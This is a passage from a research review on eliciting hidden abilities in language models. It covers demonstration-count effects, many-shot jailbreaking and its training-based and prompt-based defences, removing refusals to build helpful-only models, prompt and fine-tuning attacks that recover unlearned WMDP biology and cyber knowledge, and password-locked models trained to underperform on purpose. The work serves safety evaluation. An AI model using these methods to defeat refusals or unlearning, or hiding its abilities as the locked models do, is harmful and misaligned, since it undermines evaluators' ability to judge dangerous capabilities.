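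The other commonly cited success is translation into languages with little training data. Kalamang is the extreme case, and *Beyond Many-Shot Translation* cites earlier work by Agarwal and colleagues that found strong gains from hundreds of demonstrations. The paper's own results for Javanese and Sundanese are more modest. Two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, both built for million-token prompts, gained about 0.04 on one measure of translation quality and 0.05 to 0.06 on another, where each measure runs from roughly 0 to 1. Most of the improvement came within the first 16,000 to 65,000 tokens.

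In that study, prompts filled with instructions and responses written entirely in the target language, with no translations, did about as well as at least one of the two kinds of translated sentence pairs. Raw web text in the same language did much worse. The examples may have helped more by eliciting ability the models already had in the language than by showing them how to translate it.

Demonstrations also help when the required output is unfamiliar. In *Reinforcing Compositional Retrieval*, Long, Chen and colleagues (2025) had GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct turn questions about US geography into a formal query language. It got 11% right with randomly chosen demonstrations and between 67% and 78% with demonstrations chosen to suit each question, depending on the selection method. The model is old, but someone who tried only random demonstrations would have concluded that it could barely do the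 task.

*Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) used an artificial task that models are unlikely to have been trained on. The prompt describes a walk around an unseen graph, and the model has to work out which node lies two steps to the right of another. Every model tested did better with 32 demonstrations than with none, though the gains gradually levelled off. Demonstrations helped even when they came from a differently shaped graph, so the models could not just have been copying answers.

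More examples help little when the model already does the task well or lacks the knowledge it needs. Llama 3.3 70B improved by 3 BLEU points on English-to-German translation, a language pair that training data covers well. On GPQA, it gained 4 points with four demonstrations but lost most of that gain with 32. *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* (Dikaios, Perikos and Hatzilygeroudis, 2026) tested how well five models of 3 to 9 billion parameters judged whether one sentence follows from another, and found that a few representative demonstrations worked as well as larger sets or better.

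### Telling a suppressed ability from a weak one

The closest thing to a hidden ability in this literature is one that a strong expectation overrides. A vision-language model, which takes both images and text, often answers two when asked how many legs are visible in a picture of a three-legged peacock. It may be unable to count the legs, or it may be answering from the general fact that birds have two.

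*In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a test built to separate these explanations. Some pictures were edited so the visible answer contradicted the usual one, and matching pictures were kept in which the two agreed. The tasks were counting legs, naming colours, naming the shapes of traffic signs, judging which way an object faces and judging where one object is relative to another. Each prompt contained up to 32 demonstrations, balanced across the possible answers so the model could not gain by favouring a common one.

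With 16 demonstrations, the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL gained 27.2 points on the edited pictures and 2.9 on the normal ones. The 32-billion version gained 15.1 points on the edited pictures and lost 1.6 on the normal ones. This difference suggests that the demonstrations did more than teach the format, which should have helped equally on both kinds of picture. Models of about 30 billion parameters from five families all improved overall, by between 9.7 and 30.3 points. Sixteen pictures are unlikely to teach a model to detect legs, so the models could probably already do so.

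The researchers then tested counting, which the models do poorly, without the misleading expectation. They showed the models 8 to 16 simple shapes and asked how many there were. Demonstrations did not consistently improve accuracy, and for some counts, such as 10 and 15, it fell below zero-shot. In the leg-counting experiment, accuracy on normal pictures also fell, by 6 to 7 points, apparently because the models stopped relying on the animal's usual number of legs and started counting, which they do less reliably.

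This is one of the clearest demonstrations that prompting can bring out an ability without creating it, and it fits the account in which examples change which task the model does but not how well it can do it. But nobody trained these models to give the wrong answer. The tests also stopped at 32 demonstrations, so they don't rule out that hundreds would have taught the models to count.

### Curves that turn down

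The largest prompt often does not give the best score. Ou and colleagues report that on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, Llama 3.1 8B fell from 76% at 256 demonstrations to 73% at 512, and ran out of memory at 1,024. That three-point fall could be noise. Noise is a less likely explanation for Qwen2.5-7B, which dropped from 78% at 256 to 67% at 1,024 on QNLI, and whose score on MathQA halved between 256 and 512.

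The same results show that stopping early can be misleading. On SVAMP, Qwen2.5-7B scored 14% with no demonstrations, 11% with 8, 15% with 256 and 46% with 512. On GSM8K, its score fell from 46% to 31% with 8 demonstrations and recovered to 45% at 256 before rising to 58%. Anyone who stopped at 8 would have concluded that demonstrations lower scores. The jump on SVAMP resembles the late rise that the Bayesian law allows but the power law does not. However, the scores are reported without margins of error, and a single jump is weak evidence for the Bayesian law.

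In the Javanese and Sundanese experiments, the decline began when the prompt filled between half and all of the context window. The Qwen model's score sometimes fell to its zero-shot level or below, and its outputs suddenly became much longer, which suggests that it was no longer processing the prompt normally. The other model declined less. *Beyond Many-Shot Translation* suggests that the model's attention spreads too thinly over a very long prompt, and Upasani and colleagues offer a similar explanation, but neither study tests it. A model advertised as accepting a million tokens may therefore work best with far shorter prompts.

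A model's best score with a fixed number of demonstrations can still understate its ability. Ou and colleagues propose putting the most relevant demonstrations first and adding more until the model appears confident that it can answer. With this method, Qwen2.5-7B scored 79% on SVAMP, compared with 46% for the best fixed number of demonstrations. But Llama 3.2 3B did worse on QNLI with the method (51%) than with 512 fixed demonstrations (58%).

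### Choosing and ordering the demonstrations

A small, well-chosen set of demonstrations can match a much larger random one. On Banking-77, Upasani and colleagues selected the demonstration for each of the 77 labels that was most similar to the test question, and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 83.4%. With random selection, it needed 5,390 demonstrations to reach 82.3%. Selection only shortens the prompt, though. The 77 demonstrations came from a pool of thousands, so the method doesn't help an evaluator who has only 77 solved examples.

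Selecting demonstrations by similarity worked less well as the prompt grew, and accuracy fell to 67.4% with 70 demonstrations per label. Upasani and colleagues think this happened because the added demonstrations were increasingly redundant, while random selection kept adding variety.

Selecting demonstrations by similarity can also hurt accuracy from the start. On COVR-10, a second formal-language task in the study by Long and colleagues, selecting demonstrations by shared keywords gave 1.7% accuracy, while random selection gave 24.6%. The same keyword method had raised accuracy on the geography task from 11% to 72%. Cover-LS, a method from earlier work, did well on both tasks, scoring 71% on the geography task and 67% on COVR-10.

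For problems that need several steps of reasoning, demonstrations similar to the test question seem to be a poor choice in general. Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared the most similar demonstrations with the least similar ones across five models in *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*. The similar ones did better on Banking-77 but worse on geometry, number theory and questions about detective novels. Two geometry problems can look alike but need different methods, so a model that copies the method from one will get the other wrong.

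The order of the demonstrations also affects accuracy. Upasani and colleagues saw it vary by 2 to 3 points when they shuffled the Banking-77 demonstrations. Chung and colleagues found larger effects on reasoning problems. They represented each demonstration as a point in a space where related content lies close together, then ordered the demonstrations so that the path through the points made few sharp turns. For GPT-5.2 on geometry with 16 demonstrations, a smooth path gave 80.4% accuracy and a deliberately jagged path through the same demonstrations gave 72.7%. At 128 demonstrations, the difference was under one point.

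Chung and colleagues also conclude that, on reasoning tasks, the order of demonstrations matters more as their number grows, whereas earlier studies found the opposite for classification. Their repeated runs only partly support this. Across five orders, the standard deviation for Qwen2.5-14B on geometry doubled from 0.8 points with 16 demonstrations to 1.6 with 90. For Qwen3-14B on number theory, it stayed below one point at every number of demonstrations. Llama 3.1 8B was erratic regardless of the number of demonstrations. With 32, its standard deviation was 8 points and its average only 22%.

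### Worked reasoning and reasoning models

A demonstration for a mathematics problem can include the full working as well as the answer. Such a demonstration can be around thirty times as long as one for Banking-77, so a prompt holds at most a few hundred. Whether the working helps depends partly on whether the model is a reasoning model, one trained to write out a long chain of thought before it answers.

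Chung and colleagues tested prompts containing 16 to 128 worked solutions. Non-reasoning models, including Llama 3.3 70B, gained little and often got worse. Reasoning models mostly improved. On geometry, Qwen3-8B rose from 57.6% with 16 solutions to 67.0% with 128. Qwen3-14B stayed between 65% and 66% with up to 64 solutions, then reached 73.1% with 128. When the researchers switched off its chain of thought, it scored 65.8% with the same 128 solutions. The pattern is weaker outside mathematics. On the detective novels, Qwen3-14B fell from 76.0% to 72.7%.

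Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *From Harm to Help*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They gave five reasoning models one to three high-quality solutions to similar problems, written by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model. Accuracy fell below zero-shot for every model. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, one demonstration lowered accuracy by 6 to 16 points and three lowered it by up to 35. On GPQA, three demonstrations lowered it by 4 to 8 points. The models copied steps from the demonstrations even when those steps did not apply.

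The two results may be compatible. Wang, Liang and colleagues picked the most similar problems as demonstrations, which Chung and colleagues found to work badly. Chung and colleagues began at 16 demonstrations and reported no zero-shot scores, so their curves show that scores on some tasks were higher with 128 demonstrations than with 16, but not that they were higher than with none. A reasoning model's score could fall with the first few demonstrations and later recover, as Qwen2.5-7B's did on GSM8K. An evaluator of a reasoning model should always include the zero-shot score, because it may be the highest.

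Wang, Liang and colleagues also recovered some benefit by having the model first compare the demonstration with the new problem and write down what carries over, then solve the problem with the demonstration removed. This raised GPT-4.1's score on AIME 2025 from 34% to 48%.

Results also depend on who wrote the example solutions. Chung and colleagues had models write their own solutions and used those as demonstrations. On geometry, Llama 3.1 8B scored 23.6% with 16 textbook solutions and 35.6% with 16 of its own, even though the researchers kept only those of its solutions that ended in a wrong answer. On number theory, Qwen3-14B scored 94.4% with 128 of its own solutions and 91.2% with textbook ones. Self-written demonstrations would ease the shortage of solved examples of dangerous tasks, but a model that refuses the tasks will not write them.

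Letting the model reason before it answers can lower its scores on tasks where it has to spot a pattern across the demonstrations. *The Curse of CoT* (2025) attributes part of the harm to the reasoning putting more distance between the demonstrations and the answer. Replacing the reasoning with meaningless filler also lowered scores, while moving the reasoning ahead of the demonstrations improved them substantially.

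### Agents and current models

Many tasks that interest evaluators take dozens of actions, so the natural demonstration is a record of an expert doing the whole task. *LMAct* (Ruoss, Pardo and colleagues, 2024) tested this approach with eight models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, o1 and several versions of Gemini. The tasks were chess, tic-tac-toe, crosswords, an Atari game, walking to a target on a grid and making a simulated cheetah run. Prompts held up to 512 complete expert episodes and up to a million tokens, although usage limits restricted Claude to one episode.

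In most cases, adding more examples barely changed performance. The models nearly always lost at chess to a very weak opponent, however many expert games the prompt contained. On the cheetah task, most models did best with one or two episodes and got worse with more. However, o1-mini and o1-preview improved at tic-tac-toe until they matched the expert at 256 episodes, and Gemini models improved steadily on some versions of the grid task.

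To check whether the models could use such a prompt at all, Ruoss and colleagues tested them on the same episode it contained. All but o1-mini copied it well, so the models' difficulty was in applying the expert's play to new situations, at least when the prompt was short. Where scores declined, the models were mostly still making legal moves, but worse ones. A flat curve is the normal result on an agent task and gives an evaluator little evidence about whether the model is holding back an ability.

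These models are now two years old, and there seems to be no equally broad test of newer agents with hundreds of demonstrations. There is also little evidence on how current frontier models do on simpler tasks. The newest closed model that Chung and colleagues tested is GPT-5.2. Its score on the detective novels rose from 80.5% with 16 demonstrations to 85.7% with 128 in their original order, while its geometry score barely changed (76.0% to 75.8%). Nobody appears to have published comparable curves for GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1, although both accept far longer prompts. Stronger models may need demonstrations less because they misread instructions less often, or they may make better use of the demonstrations. In the vision-language results, bigger models gained more, which supports the second possibility, but that test was designed around one kind of error.

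### What the demonstrations convey

Researchers shuffle the answers in the demonstrations to test whether they help by showing the output format, the set of possible answers, or the mapping from each question to its answer. Shuffling destroys only the mapping.

The best-known result comes from Min and colleagues, who found in 2022 that random labels barely hurt performance, as *In-Context Fixation* (2026) recounts. *When Demonstrations Fail* (2026) found much the same in two models that process audio. Shuffling the labels did not affect how often the models used the right format, and on tasks with two or four possible labels, the models relied very little on which label went with which sound. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) added noise to the worked solutions in mathematics prompts, and the scores of Qwen2.5 models hardly changed in most settings.

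However, the set of labels matters a great deal. *In-Context Fixation* found that accuracy fell to 12% or less in models of up to 8 billion parameters when every demonstration had the same label. When the labels were five nonsense words, the models put 42% to 67% of their probability on those words. If most of the solved examples an evaluator has collected happen to share the answer "B", the prompt may lower the score of a model that knows the material.

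Some models do learn the mapping. In *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025), models learned to give systematically swapped labels, such as "hate" for harmless text, and improved with more demonstrations. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025), which swapped labels for sentiment and for logical relations between sentences, reports that small models cannot learn swapped labels. The two papers used different tasks, and their disagreement is unresolved. Wang, Wu and colleagues found that shuffling barely affected small vision-language models, which suggests that these models hardly used the content of the demonstrations.

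Chung and colleagues ran the most relevant test for long prompts. They kept every geometry question and answer but replaced all the worked solutions with a copy of the first one. This made almost no difference at 16 demonstrations, but at 128 it lowered Qwen3-8B's score by 1.3 points and Qwen3-14B's by 2.5. They take this as evidence that the models absorb the procedures, and to some extent it is. But most of Qwen3-8B's improvement came from something other than the reasoning it was shown, since between 16 and 128 demonstrations it gained 8.1 points with the irrelevant working and 9.4 with the real working.

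These results favour random shuffling over a consistent swap for an evaluator who uses shuffled answers as a control. A consistent swap gives the model a wrong rule to learn, which would lower the control score and exaggerate the value of correct answers. Prompts that also contain written instructions need a further check. *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (2026) describes a suitable test, which changes a label's meaning in the definitions, the demonstrations or both to show which one the model follows when they conflict.

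### Searching for the highest score

To find the best score a model can produce, an evaluator has to vary the number of demonstrations, how they are chosen and their order. A reasonable search might try 4, 16, 64, 256 and 1,024 demonstrations, chosen at random and by similarity, with five orders of each set, plus a well-written prompt with no demonstrations. For a reasoning model, the search should also include solutions the model wrote itself. Testing with and without reasoning before the answer is worthwhile for any model.

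A search this wide will produce some high scores by luck. Five sizes, two selection methods and five orders make 50 settings. If a model's true accuracy is 50% in all of them and the test has 250 questions, each measured score has a standard error of about 3 points. The best of 50 independent scores would then be about 7 points too high on average. Using the same questions in every setting correlates the errors, which reduces the inflation but does not remove it. The evaluator should rerun the winning setting on new questions and report that score.

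## Experiments on safety-trained models: refusals and unlearned knowledge

Refusal training and unlearning can lower a model's score on a dangerous-capability test, and examples in the prompt can sometimes raise it again. But if the examples only stop the model from refusing, the evaluator still has to check the quality of its answers.

### Declining to answer and not knowing the answer

In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) separately measured the knowledge of four leading 2024 models and their willingness to answer. To test knowledge, they used about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), which covers knowledge related to dangerous abilities without asking for anything plainly harmful. The models almost never refused these questions. To test willingness,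 they had GPT-4o rewrite the questions as open requests and kept the 39 that a safety classifier marked as unsafe.

| Model | Correct on multiple-choice chemistry | Complied with dangerous requests |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 70–75% | 10–15% |
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 10–15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 10–15% |

A test that only counted refusals would have rated o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro about the same, although o1 knew far more chemistry. The compliance rates are rough because they are based on 39 requests, but the gap between GPT-4o and the others is too large to be due to chance. Jin and colleagues later found a similar separation in twelve newer commercial models.

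Bowen and colleagues also fine-tuned five Llama 3 models to stop refusing. Llama 3.1 8B went from refusing 80% of the open-ended chemistry questions to refusing 8%, while its multiple-choice score barely changed (54% to 52%). Llama 3.2 1B went from refusing 74% to refusing 8%, but its multiple-choice scores before (22%) and after (23%) were both below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so it had been refusing questions it could not answer anyway.

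An outside evaluator can use multiple-choice questions to learn a good deal about what a refusing model knows, without overcoming its refusals. The method is limited because recognizing the right option is easier than guiding someone through long laboratory work. Open-ended answers would be better evidence, but they are hard to grade. Bowen and colleagues put little weight on their open-ended scores because the automatic grader was inconsistent.

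### What examples do to refusals

*Many-shot jailbreaking*, the 2024 study that proposed the power law, found that many examples of compliance in a prompt can weaken a model's trained refusals. Later work has measured which examples carry over to a new request and how far developers can reduce this effect.

Dai and Patel (2026), in *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, asked whether models learn a general habit of complying or something specific to harmful requests. They varied the mix of harmless and harmful requests in the examples, all with helpful answers, and measured how often four models then complied with 1,404 new harmful requests. The two kinds of example were not interchangeable in any of the four models, as they would have been if the models had learned only a general habit of complying.

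Harmless examples made Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 4 31B less likely to comply with a harmful request. In Dai and Patel's fitted equation for Gemma, going from no harmless examples to 31 halves the odds of compliance. Harmless examples had no clear effect on OLMo 3.1 32B, and they slightly raised compliance in GPT-OSS-20B, which rarely complied whatever the prompt contained. When evaluators cannot get solutions to dangerous tasks and fill the prompt with harmless ones from a neighbouring field, those examples can show the model the format but may also make it refuse more.

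The effect depends on how developers trained the model. OLMo's developers released versions from several stages of training, so Dai and Patel could compare them. Harmless examples made the model more likely to comply with harmful requests after supervised training alone, but no longer had a detectable effect after direct preference optimization. This comparison covers a single model family, and few other developers release the intermediate versions needed to repeat it.

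Dai and Patel also found that a model can copy the form of the examples and still refuse. When every example answer began with the same neutral word, Llama 3.1 8B used that word in 87% of its refusals, while Gemma almost never did. When the examples opened with an agreeable phrase, Llama copied it in about half of its refusals. This is another problem with Arora and colleagues' measure of compliance, the probability that a response opens with a set phrase. Dai and Patel used a better measure, a classifier applied to the whole response, but it only detects refusals, so a wrong or useless answer still counts as compliance.

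Developers can remove much of the effect with further training. Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on about 4,000 further examples. Some were long prompts full of unwanted answers that ended in a proper refusal or a polite reply. The rest were ordinary conversations and number puzzles, included to preserve the model's other abilities. Before this training, unwanted answers became more probable as the number of examples in the prompt grew. Afterwards, adding examples had no effect or made unwanted answers slightly less probable on three of four datasets, but still made them more probable on the fourth.

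With the longest prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged 98% of the retrained model's answers to one set of harmful questions appropriate, compared with 56% before retraining. On prompts that had led the model to insult the user, the share of answers judged appropriate rose from 4% to 100%. The retrained model learned a new artificial task from examples as well as before, and it refused fewer harmless requests. However, the researchers tested prompts of at most 8,192 tokens, far shorter than current models accept.

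In Ackerman and Panickssery's training data, a good reply always followed the run of bad ones, so the model may have learned to behave well whatever came before. In that case, the Bayesian law predicts flat curves, for the same reason it predicts that a password lock could withstand any number of correct examples.

A defence may not need training. Chen and colleagues added one fixed example of a refusal to the end of each prompt, which cut Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's compliance on a benchmark of harmful requests from 63.5% to 4.2% and hardly changed its scores on ordinary tasks. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro complied with only about 10% of the requests even without the defence. A provider could add such an example to every request without telling users, and an outside evaluator would see only that demonstrations had no effect.

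Examples are therefore an unreliable way to get past refusals, and they will probably become less reliable as developers adopt these defences. If a model keeps refusing chemistry questions after hundreds of examples, the evaluator learns something about its safety training but still can't tell whether it could answer them correctly.

### Why a helpful-only model is better

A helpful-only model is a version of a model that was not trained to refuse, or whose developer has removed its tendency to refuse. An evaluator with access to one can ask the question directly, without collecting harmful answers for the prompt. A few demonstrations may still be useful for showing the format, and the evaluator can choose them for their quality without worrying about their effect on refusals. With a model that does refuse, a prompt of weak example answers could end the refusals but also lower the quality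 of the model's answers, because the model may imitate the examples.

Developers may have to make a helpful-only model specially because, as Bowen and colleagues point out, they may train for helpfulness and refusal at the same time and so have no earlier version without refusals. Making one seems to reduce ability only slightly. None of their five Llama models lost more than 2 percentage points on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning. But a helpful-only model can still refuse some requests. Their version of Llama 3.3 70B refused 21% of the open-ended chemistry questions, and they note that models Meta had tested "without guardrails" also kept refusing some requests. Evaluators should therefore report a helpful-only model's refusal rate with its capability score.

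Removing refusals does not by itself restore knowledge that unlearning has removed or hidden, so examples might still have a use there.

### Trying to recover unlearned knowledge

Unlearning gives a fairer test of whether examples can find a hidden ability, because researchers can measure what the model knew beforehand.

In *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024) examined a version of Llama 2 7B that other researchers had trained to forget the Harry Potter books, using text that replaced details specific to the books with generic ones. When asked to continue Harry Potter passages, the model scored 0.09 on a measure of familiarity with the series, 77% below the original model. Adding the opening lines of the first book or a general summary of the series to the prompt raised its score and narrowed the gap, but did not close it. Fine-tuning the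 unlearned model on 8,000 sentences, about a tenth of the books' text, brought it close to the original's score.

Trivia questions recovered more of the model's knowledge than adding text to the prompt did. The unlearned model answered them about as well as the original, even without the added text. The unlearning had mostly stopped the model from writing in Harry Potter vocabulary, which it needed for the passages but not for choosing between two answers. An evaluator who used only the passages would have kept trying to improve the prompt, when a different kind of test would have shown more of what the model knew.

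*Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (Doshi and Stickland, 2024) applied two unlearning methods to Zephyr 7B and Llama 3 8B. LLMU makes the text to be forgotten less probable, while RMU pushes the model's internal activations on that text towards a random direction. Before each test question, Doshi and Stickland put five solved multiple-choice questions from a subject unrelated to the forgotten one, such as physics or law. They also tried rewording and translating the questions, and reported the most effective change for each model. The table shows the five cases in which adding solved questions worked best. Retraining in the table means fine-tuning on general web text.

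| Model and method | Test | Original model | Unlearned | With five examples | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, LLMU | General biology | 69.6% | 11.7% | 39.6% | 71.3% |
| Zephyr, LLMU | General biology | 64.6% | 7.4% | 25.9% | 64.7% |
| Llama, RMU | General biology | 69.6% | 13.6% | 37.6% | 69.5% |
| Llama, RMU | WMDP biology | 71.0% | 10.8% | 21.3% | 72.0% |
| Zephyr, RMU | WMDP cybersecurity | 42.0% | 10.6% | 24.1% | 41.1% |

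The examples recovered part of the lost accuracy, and retraining recovered nearly all of it. The unlearned scores are well below the 25% expected from guessing, so the models often gave no valid answer. Doshi and Stickland also report each model's accuracy on only the questions it answered. Dividing overall accuracy by this figure gives a rough estimate of the share of questions the model answered. For Llama with LLMU, the examples mainly got the model to answer, raising that share from about 20% to 62%. Accuracy on the answered questions rose much less, from 57% to 64%, so the model still knew most of the biology before it saw the examples.

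The result for Llama with RMU on WMDP biology is more worrying. The examples increased the share of questions it answered from 36% to 70%, but its accuracy on those questions stayed at about 30%, little better than guessing. An evaluator who saw the model answer most questions and get most of its answers wrong would reasonably conclude that the knowledge was gone. But retraining on web text then raised the same model's accuracy to 72%. In terms of the Bayesian law, the examples could raise accuracy only to a low limit, which further training could raise.

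Retraining may not always work this well. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) reports that unlearning methods that disturb internal representations generally resist training on unrelated data better than methods that directly lower the probability of the forgotten text. The reverse holds for training on related data. Still, an evaluator who fine-tunes an unlearned model to stop it refusing may accidentally restore the forgotten knowledge.

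Examples did worse in the newest experiment. In *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2026) applied five unlearning methods to Llama 3 8B and Zephyr 7B. Before each WMDP biology question, they put solved questions from WMDP itself, from a set of safe expert-level questions on neighbouring topics, or from school and college biology. They also searched automatically for text that would make the model answer, a method that requires access to the weights. The table gives the highest score from the three sets of examples.

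| Model and method | Unlearned | Best with examples | Automated search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama (original: 69.1%), RMU | 25.0% | 24.7% | 28.1% |
| Llama, ELM | 33.2% | 39.1% | 49.1% |
| Llama, NPO | 29.5% | 26.5% | 54.2% |
| Llama, simNPO | 26.1% | 24.7% | 60.1% |
| Llama, OrthoGrad | 27.4% | 24.8% | 62.5% |
| Zephyr (original: 65.9%), RMU | 31.7% | 28.6% | 36.4% |
| Zephyr, ELM | 26.6% | 55.8% | 49.3% |
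| Zephyr, NPO | 25.3% | 24.7% | 51.7% |
| Zephyr, simNPO | 45.6% | 26.8% | 41.4% |
| Zephyr, OrthoGrad | 30.7% | 28.8% | 47.4% |

Examples of solved questions raised the score in only two of the ten cases, both with ELM, a method that trains the model to write about the forgotten subject like a novice instead of an expert. The examples may counteract ELM because they are evidence that the writer is not a novice. That cannot be the whole explanation, because Llama with ELM gained far less from them than Zephyr with ELM. Adding more examples helped the ELM models up to a point and had no effect on the others.

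The search with access to the weights raised Llama with OrthoGrad to 62.5%, not far below the original model, while the examples left it at chance, so the examples missed much of the knowledge that remained. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) likewise reports that unlearning, like safety fine-tuning, mostly hides knowledge. RMU on Llama is the main exception in the table, since nothing Diamant and colleagues tried recovered much. But Doshi and Stickland's retraining result for the same method is a reason not to assume that the knowledge was gone.

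### Examples that break the model

Some of the low scores with examples look more like a breakdown than missing knowledge. Different methods produced the same score, 24.67%, which suggests that the models were choosing the same letter every time. Diamant and colleagues also tested 100 harmless questions on neighbouring topics. Zephyr with simNPO got 67% of them right without examples and 25% with examples, so the examples made the model fail questions it could otherwise answer.

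*A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* (Pan and Wang, 2026) found the same problem in conversations. A simulated user asked the model several questions and corrected its mistakes before asking the test question. On a broad test of general knowledge, Llama 3 8B with RMU scored 55% with no prior conversation, 61% after one about sociology, and 23% after one about the unlearned biology.

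For a model like this, solved examples of the dangerous task may be the worst thing to put in the prompt. The evaluator can check whether the examples themselves lower performance by asking harmless questions after them. If the model also scores far lower on the harmless questions than it does without the examples, its low score on the dangerous questions is not evidence that it lacks the knowledge.

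When the conversations helped, the gains were small. Among Llama models unlearned with methods other than RMU, accuracy on WMDP biology rose from 25–26% to at most 33%, compared with 67% for the original model. Conversations about sociology worked about as well as those about biology. Pan and Wang report that a fixed set of correct examples recovered more accuracy than a conversation when the examples' format matched the test, and generally less when it did not.

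Asking the model to reconsider its answer could work much better. Llama with NPO rose from 25% to 48% after changing its answer on 26% of the questions, so nearly all of the changes must have been corrections. Zephyr with NPO did not improve. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) also recovered knowledge by changing only the prompt, emphasizing the most important words in the question. A search that varies only the number of examples would miss both of these methods.

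### Did the prompt revive the knowledge or supply it?

Evaluators of unlearned models also have to tell whether a prompt elicits knowledge or teaches it. *Forget to Know, Remember to Use* (2025) distinguishes cues that bring back forgotten knowledge from knowledge that the prompt states outright. Only recovering knowledge through cues would show that unlearning had failed.

Lynch and colleagues tried to keep answers out of their summaries, and they told the automatic grader to count only details that did not already appear in the prompt. This rules out plain copying. A summary could still help a model guess what kinds of events happen in the books, but it would help the original model too. The gap between the two models narrowed, which is better evidence of revived knowledge than the rise in the unlearned model's score alone.

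Unrelated examples give stronger evidence that the prompt is not supplying the answers, since five solved law questions contain no biology. Diamant and colleagues' results for Zephyr with ELM also suggest this. Accuracy was 40% after examples from WMDP itself, 47% after safe questions on neighbouring topics and 56% after school and college biology questions. The examples closest to the test helped least, but they should have helped most if the examples were supplying the answers.

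Diamant and colleagues also show how easily a prompt can give away the answer. They had a second model write an introduction to each question and revise it until the first model answered correctly. Some introductions stated the answer, which an automatic check could catch. Others only hinted at it, and the researchers dropped the method because they found no reliable way to screen those out. Any evaluator who has one model write prompts for another faces the same risk.

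An evaluator can sometimes calculate how much a hint helps. In another test, Pan and Wang told the model that its answer was wrong and removed that option. Guessing among the remaining three would be right a third of the time. Llama with NPO answered 60% of these questions correctly, so the hint explains only part of its success. The model must have kept much of the knowledge it appeared to lack when it first answered.

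A cleaner control would give the same prompt to a similar model that had never been trained on the unlearned material. Any improvement in that model would measure what the prompt supplied, and any further improvement in the unlearned model would be revival. None of these four experiments included such a model. Making one would be expensive for dangerous biology, because someone would have to train a model without the relevant text. It would be much cheaper for invented facts, which are in no model's training data until researchers put them there.

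## Experiments on models trained to hide an ability

After unlearning, nobody can be sure how much knowledge is left in a model, so a failed attempt to recover it is hard to interpret. Greenblatt and colleagues avoided this problem by training models to hide abilities that a password brings back. The model's score with the password shows what it can do. A good elicitation method should get the model to nearly the same score without the password.

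### How to lock a model

To make the locked mathematics model, the researchers first trained a copy of DeepSeek Math 7B to be better at competition problems. They then trained Pythia 1B, a much smaller and weaker model, to imitate that copy's solutions. Without this training, Pythia often made no real attempt at the task. Finally, they fine-tuned the original DeepSeek model to give the strong copy's solution when the password appeared before and after the problem, and Pythia's solution when it did not.

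The default password was "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!" A wrong password, such as "Swordfish are the best fish," appeared in 80% of the training prompts that lacked the correct one. This presumably taught the model to respond to one particular sentence rather than any odd sentence near the problem.

The researchers locked models on four realistic tasks. In the critique task, the model explains what is wrong with faulty code. MMLU is a multiple-choice test covering subjects from law to virology.

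| Task | Locked model | Weak model it imitates | Good demonstrations needed to recover most of the ability by fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | DeepSeek Coder 7B | Pythia 1B | Often one |
| Competition mathematics | DeepSeek Math 7B | Pythia 1B | Often one |
| Code critiques | DeepSeek Coder 7B | Pythia 1B | Few, but the score levels off well below the password score |
| Multiple choice (MMLU) | Mistral 7B | Pythia 7B | A few hundred |

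### Fine-tuning on good and bad demonstrations

For the three tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on 512 demonstrations was not much better than fine-tuning on four. In a talk about the work, *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation*, Krasheninnikov (2024) said that eight demonstrations recover most of the locked mathematics ability. Multiple-choice tasks need more demonstrations because each answer is only one token long, while a worked solution has hundreds of tokens. Short answers are also easier to memorize.

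The model trained on a single demonstration between 256 and 1,024 times, so "one demonstration" understates the amount of training. The researchers chose the number of passes that gave the best test accuracy. This choice inflates the results slightly, because an evaluator working on a real model would not have a score with the password to aim for, but it is unlikely to explain gains this large.

The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. When the researchers used answers from Llama 7B, a mediocre model, the locked models ended up better than Llama 7B but often far below the scores they reached with the password, and adding demonstrations did not make up the difference. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens an evaluation of Claude 3 in which Anthropic fine-tuned the model on demonstrations from an earlier Claude. If the newer model was hiding an ability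 that the older one lacked, this training might have recovered only part of it.

Good demonstrations can also fail if the model cannot imitate them. The critique model's performance levelled off early when the researchers trained it on GPT-4's reference critiques. It came very close to its password score when they instead used critiques from the strong copy, which came from the same starting model. An evaluator who uses demonstrations written by human experts could have the same problem, because the model may find it hard to reproduce a correct solution in an unfamiliar style.

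Fine-tuning the locked model on the weak model's own answers should have left it as weak as before, but it slightly raised accuracy on two of the four tasks, which suggests that the locks were somewhat fragile. The researchers found a reliable fix only for multiple choice. The increase was small compared with the gains from good demonstrations, but it means almost any further training may disturb a lock of this kind.

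### Unlocking across subjects

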